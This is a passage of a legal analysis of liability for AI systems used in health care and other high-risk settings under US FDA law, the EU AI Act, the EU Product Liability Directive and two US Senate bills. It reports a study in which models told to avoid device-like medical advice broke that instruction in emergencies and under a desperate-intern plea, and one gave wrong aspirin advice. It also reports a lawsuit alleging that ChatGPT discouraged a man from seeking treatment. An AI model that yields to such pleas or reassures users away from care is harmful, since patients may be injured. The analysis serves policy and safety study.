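A day later OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals can buy for their staff. OpenAI (2026) advertised it with a picture of a table listing possible diagnoses and their likelihoods, and promised that patients would get to "the right diagnosis and treatment sooner". In April the company added ChatGPT for Clinicians, which Quartz (2026) reports is free for verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* suggests using it for "reasoning through differentials", which means comparing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The same page tells clinicians that they "remain responsible for all care decisions".

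The hospital product has firmer limits. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, customers may not use the product to analyse medical images, heart tracings, genetic sequences or the output of laboratory diagnostic devices. They must also verify every answer independently before making a clinical decision.

### How the FDA decides what a product is for

American law defines a medical device partly by its purpose. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Depending on the device's risk, its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it.

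The FDA can look beyond a maker's stated intentions when deciding what a product is intended for. Under 21 CFR 801.4, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, statements by the company's representatives and the product's design. It can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose not mentioned in its labelling or advertising.

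The rule makes an exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. The FDA will not conclude that a company intends an unapproved use of such a device solely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way. This exception probably doesn't help OpenAI, which has not announced any authorisation for ChatGPT and whose users are mostly not health care providers. The 230 million figure could therefore count against OpenAI, although the rule does not specify how much weight to give such knowledge.

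A disclaimer is also evidence of intent, and it can help a company whose product design and marketing match it. A chatbot sold only for writing computer code would probably not become a medical device just because a few programmers asked it about a rash. But a disclaimer does not override all other evidence of intent. The law also defines drugs by intended use, and in *United States v. Storage Spaces Designated Nos. 8 and 49* (1985), a federal appeals court treated products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use" as drugs because the circumstances showed that the seller meant people to use them instead of cocaine.

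OpenAI can argue that explaining a blood test or preparing someone for an appointment is not diagnosis. The FDA also leaves many low-risk wellness products alone, and advice on diet and exercise might qualify. These arguments are weaker if a user describes chest pain and asks what is causing it. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health already includes diagnosing people from their symptoms, and that the FDA should intervene.

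More than 260 physicians advised OpenAI, including on how urgently the chatbot should encourage users to see a clinician. The FDA could treat this as evidence that OpenAI designed the product for medical decisions. But if it did, a company could look less like a device maker by doing less medical testing. DuPont faced a similar problem when its detailed warning to Vitek became evidence that the company knew about the danger.

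### The exemption for clinicians' software

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device, even if it helps with diagnosis. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
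- It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January with a minor correction. It is guidance and does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

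The FDA treats software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, so ChatGPT Health cannot use the exemption. OpenAI has to argue that the product does not diagnose or treat anyone, or that its risk is low enough for the FDA to choose not to regulate it.

The two products for professionals have a better chance. A list of treatment options for a doctor to consider can meet the conditions. Software that gives a single specific answer does not, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, it would tolerate software that recommends a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms and medical history. It would also tolerate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts trouble in the next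 24 hours.

OpenAI's ban on images, heart tracings and genetic sequences closely follows the first condition in the list. The ban helps the company define what the hospital product is for. But if the software still interprets any scan a doctor uploads, the FDA could give more weight to the software's design than to the contract.

Independent review may be the hardest requirement for a general model to meet. The FDA recommends that vendors describe how they developed the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. In one FDA example, a tool that ranks depression treatments is a device because it provides neither the full studies nor an indication of which ones best match the patient, so a doctor cannot properly check the ranking. ChatGPT's citations partly solve this problem, but they do not show what evidence the model overlooked.

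In September 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* page still listed the January guidance as final. The agency does not seem to have taken public action against ChatGPT Health.

### Answers that resemble a device's

Instructing a model to stay within the exemption may not keep it there. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support health professionals without giving specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked for advice in five medical settings, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose, and ran each scenario five times.

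Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the instructions. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. The researchers also tried to make the models break the rules with a plea from a desperate intern. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 80% of its answers to the plea, or 68% with the added examples, both lower than the 100% for the plain request.

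These percentages come from only 25 answers per model, and both models date from 2024. The study also used the FDA's older guidance. The results for emergencies would probably be similar under the new version, because it still treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device.

Breaking the instructions could help the patient. GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and a refusal could have been fatal. But Weissman and colleagues also report that Llama-3 recommended aspirin for an overdose, a severe allergic reaction and a stroke. Aspirin treats neither of the first two and can make a stroke worse if bleeding caused it. These examples cast doubt on their description of all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate.

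A hospital that has promised its vendor that it will keep a model within certain limits would therefore need more than a written instruction. It could, for instance, block some requests before they reach the model and test how the whole system handles emergencies.

### Fewer warnings in the answers

Models have also become less likely to state that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, posed 500 questions based on common internet searches, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not qualify.

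| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% about drug safety. It is odd that warnings were less common on these two topics, since a wrong answer about an emergency or a drug interaction can do harm within hours.

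The researchers also submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of its answers about the other images. Disclaimers almost disappeared from the other three 2025 models' answers, but a simple average of all four is still about 10%.

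Sharma and colleagues tested the models through their APIs, so their figures leave out any standing notice in a chatbot's app. They also did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. A warning on every answer might become as easy to ignore as the prompts in McGee's Tesla. The newest models in the study came out in early 2025, so the study cannot show how often current models give disclaimers.

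More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers with images. This may just be because newer models were both more accurate and less cautious. A user who never opens the terms may now receive a confident medical answer with no sign that the terms exclude diagnosis.

### When a clinician relies on the answer

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field, and that this caused the injury. As in the hospital database example, the vendor's disclaimer gives the doctor no defence and may help the patient's case.

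Silvertooth (2026), a psychiatrist who spent two years on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, makes the same point in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*. Silvertooth writes that reviewers considered what a reasonably prudent doctor would have done and never asked about the software's terms. This is one person's account of professional discipline, not malpractice trials, and Silvertooth advises health technology companies and investors on physician liability, but the account is consistent with the general law.

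Silvertooth suggests that doctors read each disclaimer as a task. If the terms warn that the output may contain errors, the doctor has to look for them. But proper review requires the patient's records and enough time to compare them with the output, and the doctor may have bought the tool to save that time.

Some mistakes are easier to find than others. A doctor can compare an AI-written note with their own memory of the appointment, look up a drug dose or open a cited study. A diagnosis that the model left out is harder to notice, because there is nothing on the screen to check. The FDA recognises this as a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. People may follow bad advice from software, or fail to act because it did not prompt them. A single doctor also sees too few cases to work out how often a model is wrong about a particular kind of patient,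 though a large hospital could measure this if it collected the results.

The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it may itself be negligent if it introduces a tool without testing it or training staff. Its contract with the vendor determines what it can recover from them. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at 12 months' fees, though a large hospital group may negotiate better terms.

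A doctor who signs up for ChatGPT for Clinicians independently could be in a worse position. The service is free, so if the same cap of 12 months' fees applies, the cap would be zero. The doctor's malpractice insurer would then probably bear the loss. The doctor's employer might also have to pay for a mistake involving a tool it did not choose. OpenAI notes that many clinicians use their own AI tools because their organisations are slow to adopt them.

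### A pastor's delayed treatment

On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blocked lung artery that nearly killed him. He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and putting engagement and profit before safety, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He also says the chatbot often combined its advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

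OpenAI's warnings are more relevant here than in *Raine*, because Winters was an adult and his injury depended on his believing what the chatbot told him. The company can argue that he should not have trusted the chatbot over a doctor. Winters can reply that a general warning about mistakes does little to protect someone whom a chatbot repeatedly reassures about particular symptoms. He must also prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism or made it less severe.

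Winters cannot sue OpenAI simply for selling an unapproved medical device, because private individuals cannot enforce the federal device law. His lawyers could still use the company's health marketing to argue that it expected people to rely on ChatGPT for medical advice. That argument's strength will depend on what OpenAI had advertised by the time of the conversations. No court seems to have ruled on the claims yet.

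### People who have no doctor

The main argument for letting chatbots give medical advice is that many people would otherwise get none. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, presented the product as a response to problems with access to care. Without a chatbot, someone who cannot afford an appointment may search the web or wait to see whether the symptoms pass. Refusing every medical question would be safer for the chatbot's vendor but might leave that person worse off.

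The best evidence OpenAI offers comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya. OpenAI reports that an assistant built on its models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in routine primary care. This is a real benefit, but clinicians were using the assistant and could reject its suggestions, so the result does not show that patients do better using a chatbot without a clinician. The figure of 230 million weekly users shows demand for the advice but does not measure whether it helps them.

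Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the overall effect. Suppose that, among people with worrying symptoms and no doctor, a chatbot persuades 30 to go to hospital who would have stayed at home, and five to stay at home who would have gone. If all 35 needed treatment, the chatbot has helped more people than it has harmed, but only the five have a reason to sue. The numbers could just as easily be reversed. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people without a doctor do, and how they fare, with and without a chatbot.

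## European law: when excluding a use in the terms is not enough

A company that sells AI in the European Union (EU) must deal with two laws. The AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets out who must make an AI system safe before anyone uses it. The Product Liability Directive, adopted the same year, sets out who must compensate people injured by a defective product. A clause excluding high-risk uses can reduce a vendor's duties under the AI Act, but it cannot take away an injured person's claim under the directive.

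### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

The AI Act places most duties on the provider. This is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system in its work. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the bank is the deployer and the software's maker is the provider.

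The distinction matters most for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. The second is AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

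The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, test it, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the rules before selling it. The deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. The provider's duties cost much more, so companies have good reason to care which role they have.

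Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats this definition. Evidence of the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, marketing, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not mention the provider's knowledge of how customers use the system, which the FDA can consider in the United States.

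### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or another company takes on the provider's duties in three situations. The first is when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, as a bank might with a scoring system, although its contract with the maker can divide the duties differently. The second is when it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk, as the bank might by retraining the scoring system for business loans to individuals. The third is when it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, as an employer might by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

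The Act does not specify how much an employer must do before it counts as having changed a chatbot's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. On a strict reading, a small shop that regularly ranks applicants with ChatGPT could have to do the testing and documentation expected of a software company. Most small shops would not know this or be able to do the work.

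The company that first sold the system stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out this duty in July 2026. The first provider must supply enough technical documentation for the new one to assess compliance. It must also disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. If a vendor has found that its chatbot ranks people with career breaks too low, it must tell the employer.

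The vendor does not have to hand over anything under this rule if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer still becomes the provider. DuPont disclaimed medical use of Teflon and also told Vitek about the failed experiments, whereas a chatbot vendor can use its exclusion as a reason to withhold its test results.

One argument for the exception is that without it, a vendor that excluded hiring decisions would have to assist every employer that ignored its terms. Employers can also choose a vendor that allows the use. But some will use the system for hiring anyway, and they will know less about its faults than if the vendor had said nothing about high-risk uses.

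Under the Act, a model is only part of a system, which also includes whatever people need to use the model, such as an interface. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's general model is the tool's provider simply because it developed the tool. Article 25(4) then requires the company and the model's vendor to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply.

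The omnibus added AI models to this paragraph, which has no exception for vendors that have excluded high-risk use. The paragraph does exempt those who publish free and open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A vendor could still argue that it never supplied its model for hiring, and it could refuse to sign an agreement and close the company's account. A separate rule, in force since August 2025, also requires vendors of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. That documentation may be too general to help much with a hiring tool.

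Under the omnibus, authorities will be able to fine companies that breach these duties to cooperate. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two applies.

### What counts as excluding a use

The draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 make it difficult in two ways for a vendor to keep a general chatbot out of the high-risk category with one sentence in its terms.

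The Commission's draft first covers systems that a company presents as broadly applicable. If the company's materials do not consistently limit the system or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and the system will count as high-risk. The relevant materials include terms of service and usage policies, as well as those named in the Act's definition of intended purpose.

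Under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms is "insufficient" if the company's overall presentation, examples or product positioning in effect promote those uses. A vendor whose terms forbid using its product for hiring decisions would have trouble relying on that ban if its website carried a case study about a recruiter who shortlists candidates with the product. The Commission wants any limit to be clear, concrete and the same in all the company's materials.

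This fits poorly with how AI companies' terms have developed. OpenAI's usage policies allow automated high-stakes actions in medicine and employment if a human reviews them, so the policies do not exclude those uses. On the draft's reasoning, a general chatbot sold under such a policy could itself be high-risk, with OpenAI as the provider from the start. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change what a system is for.

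A vendor that wants to avoid the high-risk rules may therefore do better to ban a use outright than to allow it with sensible conditions. If vendors do this, customers who ignore the ban will no longer have instructions to follow. A ban would at least be clear, and a vendor that took it seriously would also have to stop advertising the use.

The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor could argue that the draft guidelines blur this distinction by treating a use as intended because the vendor failed to exclude it. The Commission's best answer is that a company that advertises a product for almost everything has chosen a very wide purpose. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, because the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

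The Commission's guidelines do not seem to be final yet. The Commission was supposed to publish them by 2 February 2026, missed that date, and then accepted comments on the draft until 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. However, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says there is no formal timetable. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the guidelines anyway, so a company that departs from them will need to record its reasons.

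The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet either. The omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

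### What the directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Member states must write the new rules into their own law by 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet ruled on them.

The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly treats software as a product, and a claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Its preamble states that this includes software that customers use over the internet and that AI providers count as manufacturers. An update that substantially changes a product makes it a new product from that moment, so a model released in 2025 could come under the new rules after such an update.

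Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work
- the loss or corruption of data not used for work.

A claimant can recover the financial losses that follow from such harm, including medical bills and lost income, but cannot claim for financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. The directive would therefore not have helped Delta, St Albans council or Jake Moffatt, who lost only money.

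The directive also does not cover some harms from uses that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring and credit. An applicant rejected by a biased system has usually suffered none of the harms on the directive's list and would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

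Chatbots raise a further difficulty, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot vendor could argue that a wrong answer is likewise only information. The injured person could reply that software generated the answer for them individually, and that the preamble covers harm software causes "through its execution". That reply seems stronger where the software acts on its own output, for example by setting the dose on a pump.

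### Foreseeable use and the value of a warning

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which is wider than its intended purpose. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. Under this test, Tesla would have found it hard to argue that a driver's inattention was outside the foreseeable use of Autopilot.

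According to the preamble, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A high-risk-use clause still matters, because Article 7 makes the product's presentation and instructions relevant. If a vendor excludes a use prominently and never promotes it, the public has less reason to expect the product to be safe for that use. But a vendor would struggle to argue that the use was unforeseeable if it can see thousands of customers using its model that way.

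A vendor could therefore keep its system out of the AI Act's high-risk category by never offering it for a high-risk use, and still be liable under the directive because it should have expected people to use it that way.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product is defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that ignores them may therefore face a fine and find it harder to defend a claim.

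Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, someone suing over an AI system can establish that difficulty without explaining how the system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Who is liable, and what a contract can change

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, including for defective components that it built in or allowed others to build in. The maker of such a component is liable too if the component made the product defective. If either is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

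A component maker has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. This defence resembles the American component-parts rule that protected DuPont, but it places the burden of proof on the component maker. Under the directive, a company can also usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates under its control.

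If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. Under Article 13, a company's liability does not shrink because someone else contributed to the accident, but it can if the injured person was at fault. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, and Florida law made it pay only that share of the compensation. If a European court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the bystanders the full compensation and would have to pursue the driver for his share.

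Article 15 requires member states to ensure that no contract term limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. It also bars them from capping that liability in their own laws. The ban on such contract terms applies even if the injured person accepted them.

The directive gives companies more freedom in contracts with each other. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds software into its product can agree in advance not to seek recourse from the software's maker if the software is defective. This applies only if the maker was a small enterprise when it released the software. EU rules define that as fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The staff, turnover and assets of linked companies also count, so a large group cannot use the rule by selling through a small subsidiary.

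### A triage tool

Suppose that in 2029 a large American company sells access to a general AI model under terms that exclude medical triage. A German start-up uses the model anyway, in a tool that reads nurses' notes and ranks the patients waiting in an emergency department. A hospital buys the tool. The tool gives a low rank to a patient whose notes describe signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the patient waits five hours and loses a leg. A court would award the patient €600,000.

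| Organisation | Role under the AI Act | Main duties before the injury | Can the patient sue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk assessment, testing, documentation, proof of compliance | Yes, as the tool's manufacturer |
| Model vendor | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation and a written agreement with the start-up | Yes, if the model was a defective component |
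| Hospital | Deployer | Following instructions, competent oversight, monitoring | Under national negligence law, but not the directive |

#### Before the injury

The start-up could not avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its tool only sorts a queue. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a system that prioritises emergency patients is high-risk under the Commission's draft even if it performs no clinical assessment. If the tool also gives guidance on treating individual patients, it will probably be a medical device, and the start-up must comply with both sets of rules. The omnibus lets it do so through the medical device assessment procedure.

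The start-up should have a written agreement with the vendor about the information it needs, but it has probably not asked for one because it is breaking the vendor's terms. It may have tested its tool carefully and still not know that the model tends to miss symptoms written in nurses' shorthand, even if the vendor does. The exclusion has not prevented the use, and it has made the start-up less likely to ask the vendor questions that might have revealed the fault.

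#### After the injury

The patient's easiest claim is against the start-up. If the tool did not keep the logs the AI Act requires, the court can presume the tool was defective. Instructing nurses to check every ranking would not make a defective tool safe, and the start-up would owe no less if a nurse failed to check one.

The claim against the vendor depends much more on what went wrong. If the start-up gave the model only a one-line summary that left out the patient's temperature and blood pressure, the vendor could blame the tool's design and would have a good defence under Article 11(1)(f). The defence would be weaker if the notes were complete and the model misread a plain sentence about the symptoms. It would probably fail if the start-up's tool had worked until the vendor replaced the model with a worse version. The vendor could not then avoid liability by showing that the original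 model was sound when released, because the vendor controlled the update.

In each of these versions, the vendor can cite its exclusion as evidence that nobody was entitled to expect the model to be safe for triage. But the patient, who has never heard of the vendor, can sue both companies for the full €600,000 without first working out each company's share of the fault.

#### Between the companies

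The clause matters more once the patient has been compensated. If the start-up paid, it can seek a contribution from the vendor under national law. The vendor will reply that the start-up broke the use restriction and that the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, say €40,000.

It is unclear whether the cap would hold. The vendor is too large to benefit from Article 12(2), and the start-up could argue that this special permission for small firms would be unnecessary if every firm could already limit recourse by contract. The vendor could answer that Article 15 bans such terms only against the injured person and that Article 14 leaves recourse to national law. The vendor's reading seems stronger, but national law may still limit the cap. German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses.

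If the vendor pays the patient first, it can use any indemnity in its terms to recover the money from the start-up, provided the start-up can pay. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent, but these would not reimburse the vendor.

The outcome changes when the supplier is the smaller company. Suppose a 20-person firm sells a specialised language model to a large maker of medical devices, which agrees to waive recourse. The patient can still sue both, but if the device maker pays, it bears the whole loss. That may encourage the device maker to test the model thoroughly before building it in.

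#### If the hospital builds the tool

A hospital could bypass the start-up by subscribing to the vendor's general chatbot and instructing it to rank patients. The hospital would probably become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it had changed the chatbot's purpose. If the vendor had clearly ruled out such changes, the vendor would not have to tell the hospital about known failures. The hospital might also become a manufacturer under the directive, which covers organisations that develop a product for their own use or substantially modify one. The preamble includes products made for publicly funded services, so a public hospital could not assume it was exempt.

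If the vendor had advertised the chatbot to emergency departments, the draft guidelines' reasoning suggests that it would have been high-risk from the start, despite the exclusion in the vendor's terms. The vendor would then be the provider, and the hospital would have only a deployer's duties unless it substantially modified the chatbot or put its own name on it.

### Industry's objections

Businesses have complained most effectively about timing. More than 110 companies in the EU lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Their complaint was reasonable, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that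 the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

Lawmakers accepted much of this argument. In the omnibus, they acknowledge that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they delayed the rules partly for that reason. The delay puts injured people at a disadvantage, because they cannot use a breach of the rules to establish a presumption of defect until the rules apply. Other safety laws, such as those on medical devices, may serve the same purpose.

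Companies that make regulated products also faced overlapping requirements. The omnibus moves AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main rules and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift some AI Act duties where existing safety law gives equal protection. This addresses the complaint about duplication reasonably well, provided the Commission finishes the replacement requirements on time.

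Vendors of general models mainly object that they cannot foresee everything their customers will build. Two provisions partly meet this objection. The directive lets a vendor blame the finished product's design, and under the draft guidelines an exclusion counts if the vendor applies it consistently. A vendor may still have to defend many lawsuits that it eventually wins, as DuPont did, and the directive has no equivalent of the American law that lets suppliers of implant materials leave a lawsuit early. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers should remain responsible for defects in the software they control because digital technology lets them keep control of a product after they release it. That reasoning is weaker for a model that customers have downloaded, as it is for Teflon, because the supplier has less control over how it is used.

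The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company is liable for the software's defects instead of the developer. A volunteer who publishes a small model is therefore unlikely to be liable. The exemption less clearly covers a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services, and the preamble does not address that situation.

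Lawmakers offered the recourse waiver to small firms that sell software because they reasoned that the software sector needs a high degree of innovation. The waiver does not reduce the injured person's compensation, because the product's manufacturer remains liable. But the small firm needs its customer's agreement, and a large customer may refuse. Even with a waiver, the injured person can sue the small firm directly for the full amount, so the firm still needs insurance.

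Companies also worry about disclosure, since a claimant's lawyers might ask for training data or internal test results. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and lets courts keep trade secrets confidential. According to its preamble, the remaining burden is justified because manufacturers know far more than injured people about how their products work. In the triage case, internal tests might be the only evidence that the vendor knew the model misread nurses' notes.

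## Two United States bills on who bears AI liability

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches to who should pay when AI causes harm. The *AI LEAD Act* would make vendors liable for defective AI and restrict contract terms that limit their liability. The *RISE Act of 2025* would protect vendors from lawsuits over mistakes made while a licensed professional was using their product, if they disclosed how the product works and where it fails. Congress has passed neither bill.

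### Liability under the AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the "developer", its term for the vendor, in federal court. The claimant would have to prove that one of these caused the harm:

- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
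- a broken promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the vendor had taken every possible care

To prove careless design, the claimant would have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

Harm under the bill includes financial loss, damage to reputation and distress, so in this respect the bill is wider than the European directive. But it is inconsistent about who can sue. The definitions include companies as possible claimants, while the section creating the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A business in Delta's position might therefore have no claim under the bill.

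A deployer would be liable as if it were the vendor if it substantially modified the product in a way the vendor neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, or if it deliberately misused the product, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse caused the harm. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the claimant had also sued the vendor and the vendor could pay. If the vendor was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. A hospital would therefore have a reason to check a start-up's finances before buying its software.

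Many states already have similar rules for shops that sell defective goods. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses.

The rule on misuse would make high-risk-use clauses more important. If a vendor's terms excluded diagnosis and a clinic still used the product to diagnose a patient, the patient could sue the clinic as though it had built the product. The patient might also have a claim against the vendor, because the fourth ground covers foreseeable misuse.

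Under the bill, courts would infer the intended use from the target market and distribution method only if the vendor had not specified one. A vendor could therefore argue that an exclusion in its terms outweighs advertisements aimed at doctors. That argument would be much weaker before the FDA or under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

### What "unreasonably" leaves to the courts

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would make a contract term unenforceable if it "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability". The section covers contracts between vendors and deployers as well as the terms that consumers accept. The European directive protects only the injured person from such terms, so section 201 would give more help to a deployer trying to recover money from its vendor.

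The bill does not define "unreasonably", list factors for a court to consider or specify who has the burden of proof. Neither does Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A cap of 12 months' fees might be reasonable for a hospital group that accepted it in return for a lower price, but not for a small clinic that clicked to accept. English courts have a list of factors for such cases, and the vendor has the burden of proof. American courts might instead look to their decisions on unconscionable terms, which have often favoured vendors, as in *Mortenson*.

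The ban on waiving "any right" adds to the uncertainty, because a cap arguably waives the right to damages above it. But if that made every cap void, the word "unreasonably" would have little purpose. Courts usually avoid such readings, so they would probably uphold some caps.

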